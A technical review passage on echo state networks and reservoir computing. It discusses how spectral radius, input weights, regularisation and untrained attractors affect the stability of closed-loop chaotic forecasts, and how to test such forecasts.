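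Lu and colleagues then varied the input strength from 0.004 to 0.02, retrained the readout each time, and ran each closed loop for up to 800 time units. The runs left the attractor at exactly the strengths where the transverse exponent was positive. The exponent changed sign near 0.013, while the internal weights, and therefore the spectral radius, stayed the same.

These strengths were unusually low. At strengths between 0.05 and 0.5, the average transverse exponent of ten random reservoirs was safely negative, provided that the regression penalised large output weights. Without the penalty, the average was higher and the exponent varied much more between reservoirs. The penalty can therefore matter as much to a forecast's stability as any property of W.

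### Eigenvalues that training moves

Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) studied the closed-loop matrix in *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics*. They trained random reservoirs of 200 units on the Lorenz system. The internal matrix had a spectral radius of only 0.4. Its largest singular value was about 0.8 by the usual estimate for random matrices, so Jaeger's condition probably guaranteed the echo state property.

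In one of these reservoirs, training moved 23 eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix outside a radius of 0.4 around zero, although the Lorenz system has only three variables. An eigenvalue outside that radius may still be less than one in magnitude, but it means that some pattern of activity fades more slowly than the designer intended.

Oishi and colleagues took states from a driven run, randomly changed each unit's value by up to 0.001, and let the network run in closed loop for 3,000 steps. They counted a run as successful if its last 1,000 predictions stayed near the Lorenz attractor. In one reservoir, only 71% of 500 disturbed starts succeeded, and the success rate varied between reservoirs. Across 20 reservoirs with the same spectral radius but different random weights, forecast length ranged from 2.4 to 17.0 Lyapunov times, with a median of 12.4. A Lyapunov time is the time in which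 a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The remedy that Oishi and colleagues propose is to choose the input weights so that training can move only a few eigenvalues. With one input channel, the idea is easy to check. Let the input weights form a vector v that is an eigenvector of W, with eigenvalue μ. Then

(W + v W_out) v = (μ + W_out v) v,

so v remains an eigenvector, and training can change its eigenvalue. Oishi and colleagues prove that all the other eigenvalues stay where they were. For the three variables of the Lorenz system, they use three directions that W maps only into combinations of one another, and then exactly three eigenvalues can move.

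One version of this design uses W itself, and the other needs only measurements of how the reservoir responds. In tests of each version, all 20 reservoirs forecast the Lorenz system for at least 16.7 Lyapunov times, and at least 97% of disturbed starts returned to the attractor. The evidence that the design works comes from these runs, because the eigenvalues describe the closed loop only near its resting state, as in the counterexamples of 2006 and 2012.

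The measurement-based version of the design used the same settings for all 134 chaotic systems in a collection. It forecast 44 of them accurately for more than 20 Lyapunov times, but 46 for less than one.

### Attractors that nobody trained

A closed loop can reproduce the training data correctly and still have other stable patterns. *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020) describes a reservoir with a spectral radius of 0.7 that learned to reproduce two chaotic attractors, and reports tests that started the closed loop from 1,000 random states. When the training data from both attractors had equal weight, the tests found a stable resting state between the two. When the second attractor had slightly more weight, another resting state appeared closer to that attractor. Neither resting state was in the training data, and the paper calls them "untrained attractors".

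*Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (2025) further restricts the term "untrained attractor" to one that was absent from training and did not develop out of a trained attractor as some parameter of the network changed. An attractor that did develop this way is called a "generated attractor". It may be a reasonable extrapolation from the data, whereas an untrained attractor has no such connection to the data.

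*Exploring the origins of switching dynamics in a multifunctional reservoir computer* (2024) reports that a closed-loop network can switch back and forth between a trained attractor and an untrained one. The paper suggests that competing attractors lose their stability one after another, and that the network then wanders among their remnants because the activation function keeps its states bounded.

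One easily predicted kind of untrained attractor is the mirror image of a trained one. Magri and colleagues point out that if a network has no bias, reversing the sign of a closed-loop state reverses the sign of the next state. Every attractor therefore either is symmetric around zero or has a mirror image. The unit that predicted −1.436 had settled into the mirror image of its training data. A constant bias inside the tanh breaks this symmetry. By calculation, the unit in this example has only the correct resting state when it is given a bias of 0.6 and its readout is retrained. A bias does not rule out other kinds of untrained attractors.

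A second stable response in the driven reservoir would mean that the echo state property has failed. In closed loop, a second stable response can appear even when the property is certain to hold, so a replica test on driven data can't detect it.

### How far a small error can grow

Abbajee and colleagues studied closed-loop forecasts with reservoirs whose internal matrices were symmetric with a spectral radius of about 0.94, which guarantees the echo state property. They trained 50 reservoirs on each of three systems: the logistic map, the two-variable Hénon map, and the Lorenz system in steps of about 0.1 time units.

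Their basic bound follows from a short argument. Suppose that one step of the true system stretches the distance between two states at most L-fold, and that the network's one-step error is never more than ε. If the forecast is already off by E_n, the true system would turn this into an error of at most L E_n, and the network adds at most ε:

E_(n+1) ≤ L E_n + ε.

Starting without error, this gives after n steps

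E_n ≤ ε (1 + L + … + L^(n−1)) = ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

If a map stretches errors at most fourfold, the error after ten steps is at most (4¹⁰ − 1)/3 = 349,525 times the largest one-step error. A one-step error of 0.000001 may grow to 0.35, and one step later the bound is 1.4. The values of the logistic map all lie in an interval slightly shorter than 1, so a bound of 1.4 would exclude none of them. Proving the echo state property does not improve the bound, which depends on the network only through its one-step errors.

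Actual errors grow more slowly because the system rarely passes through the places where it stretches most. Abbajee and colleagues therefore also derived a local bound, which uses the stretching along each forecast's path. The table gives median values for one selected reservoir per system.

| System | Error after one step | Error after ten steps | Local bound after ten steps | Worst-case bound after ten steps | Size of the region |
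|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.019 | 0.98 |
| Hénon map | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | 2.9 |
| Lorenz system | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 1,400 | 84 |

For the Lorenz system, the worst-case bound after ten steps is far larger than the region containing the data, while the local bound remains informative for 26 steps.

Abbajee and colleagues checked the bounds about 3.5 million times across all 150 reservoirs and found no violation. As a negative control, they repeated the check on the selected reservoirs with stretching factors reduced to 30% of their true values for the two maps and 10% for the Lorenz system. The reduced bounds failed in 91% of those checks, so the test could detect a wrong bound. The 3.5 million checks are strongly dependent because many concern successive steps of the same forecasts. Since the bounds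 are proved, the checks mainly confirm that the calculations were right and the assumptions held.

A forecaster can't compute these bounds without the system's equations, which are needed for both L and ε. The training data aren't enough to determine ε, because it is the largest error along the predicted path, which may pass through states absent from those data. The average training error is a poor substitute for ε. For the selected Lorenz reservoir, the largest one-step error was 207 times the median.

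The closed loops learned more than single-step prediction. For the two maps, the closed loops of the selected reservoirs had a counterpart to every true cycle of up to four steps within the region of the data. The selected Lorenz reservoir reproduced the system's two resting states within the region, but the search found 20 other resting states of its closed loop, all outside the region. One corresponds to a third true resting state that the data never approach. Abbajee and colleagues did not investigate these states further, so it is unclear whether any attract nearby runs.

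### Does it help to work near the edge of stability?

Many users set the spectral radius close to one in the hope of better forecasts. Ceni and Gallicchio explain that the usual reason is memory. A reservoir that contracts strongly loses information about its input quickly, so it should work best just inside the border where the echo state property fails. But they object that the rule doesn't put a reservoir there, because a spectral radius of one places only the largest eigenvalues near the border. The others are smaller, so most patterns of activity fade quickly, and they fade even faster when input saturates the units.

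Their alternative mixes an ordinary reservoir with a random orthogonal matrix O, which preserves all lengths:

x(n+1) = β tanh(W x(n) + W_in u(n+1)) + (1 − β) O x(n).

If the largest singular value of W is below one, this network has the echo state property for every input. With β = 0.1 and a largest singular value of 0.9, each step multiplies the distance between two copies of the network by a factor between 0.81 and 0.99. All patterns therefore fade slowly, so the network can have a long memory and still keep the echo state property. Ceni and Gallicchio report that the design can reach the theoretical maximum of short-term memory and that it significantly outperforms standard echo state networks at modelling nonlinear series from their own past values.

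Forecasting depends on more than memory. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Model-free prediction of spatiotemporal dynamical systems with recurrent neural networks*, rescaled the internal weights of reservoirs that forecast three kinds of system varying in both space and time. For each kind, the error was lowest within a certain interval of spectral radii. They suggested that too large a radius makes the units act too much in unison to capture the target system's behaviour, but they had no analytic explanation for the interval. Their result supports tuning the radius for each task and does not show that the edge is best in general.

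Gallicchio's 2019 error maps are also compatible with this view. They support staying inside the region where the echo state property holds, but not moving as close to its border as possible.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tasks need different amounts of memory. Oishi and colleagues obtained long Lorenz forecasts at a spectral radius of 0.4. Their networks received all three variables, which together determine what the system does next, so in principle they needed no memory of earlier measurements. The Mackey-Glass equation with a delay of 30 uses a value from 30 time units earlier, and Jaeger's network received only one value at a time. It therefore had to retain earlier values, so his effective spectral radius of 0.95 makes sense.

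Magri and colleagues recommend a spectral radius close to one for systems with a long memory. They tune it together with the input scaling and the penalty on output weights, and they show that the best combination differs between random reservoirs of the same design. A published value is therefore a starting point for tuning.

### Two mistakes in practice

A spectral radius below one does not guarantee reliable forecasts. The reservoir may lack the echo state property, although this seems to be rare in large random reservoirs. More often, the reservoir forgets its initial state as it should, but the closed loop is unstable or has untrained attractors. The spectral radius of W does not indicate how fragile an ordinary closed loop is. When Oishi and colleagues added a random matrix with a largest singular value of only 0.0001 to the closed-loop matrix, networks with random input weights lost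 the Lorenz attractor in 74% of runs, compared with 7% and 13% for the team's two designs.

The opposite mistake is to reject a good network because its spectral radius is above one. Such a network may still reliably forget its initial state on the data it will receive, and it may retain more of the past input than the networks that pass the test. Rejecting it usually reduces accuracy somewhat, while the first mistake can lead someone to act on a forecast unrelated to the system. Excluding every network without a guarantee is reasonable where stability has to be provable, as in some control tasks. The test should then be the largest singular value or diagonal Schur stability rather than the spectral radius, and a closed loop needs a separate proof.

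In other applications, a forecaster can replace the rule with tests on data not used in training or tuning. The first is the replica test in driven operation, including starts in quiet stretches. The report should give the number of starts, the length of the runs, and the largest remaining distance between the copies' states. It should also give the largest difference between their predictions, because the readout can magnify a small difference between states. Abbajee and colleagues used no penalty on output weights, and the readout of their selected logistic-map reservoir could stretch a difference up to 22,000-fold, so two states 0.000001 apart could give predictions that differ by about 0.02.

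Closed-loop runs need a separate test, again starting from many points along the held-out data. Magri and colleagues warn that a single validation stretch often covers only a small part of a chaotic attractor. The spread of forecast lengths is therefore more informative than the longest one. Some runs should start from slightly disturbed states, to see whether the network returns to the attractor, and others from random states, to look for untrained attractors. If 3% of disturbed starts fail, about 100 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The test should cover several random reservoirs, unless the forecaster plans to use one particular network and tests that one.

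These runs must also be much longer than the intended forecasts, or they will miss failures like the one Lu and colleagues found.

Finally, the forecaster should report how the error grows with each step ahead, including the median and the worst cases. If the system's own Lyapunov exponent λ is known or can be estimated from data, Abbajee and colleagues offer a rough guide to how many steps a forecast remains useful:

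n_max = (1/λ) ln(1 + (e^λ − 1) D/ε),

where D is the size of the region that contains the data and ε is now a typical one-step error. For the logistic map, reducing the one-step error tenfold adds fewer than five steps. A version of this formula predicted when the median error would reach a tenth of D to within about 25% for the three selected reservoirs. If the measured error grows much faster than the system's own rate, an unstable direction in the closed loop is a likely cause. A slower instability would not show up in this comparison, and only the long runs would reveal it.
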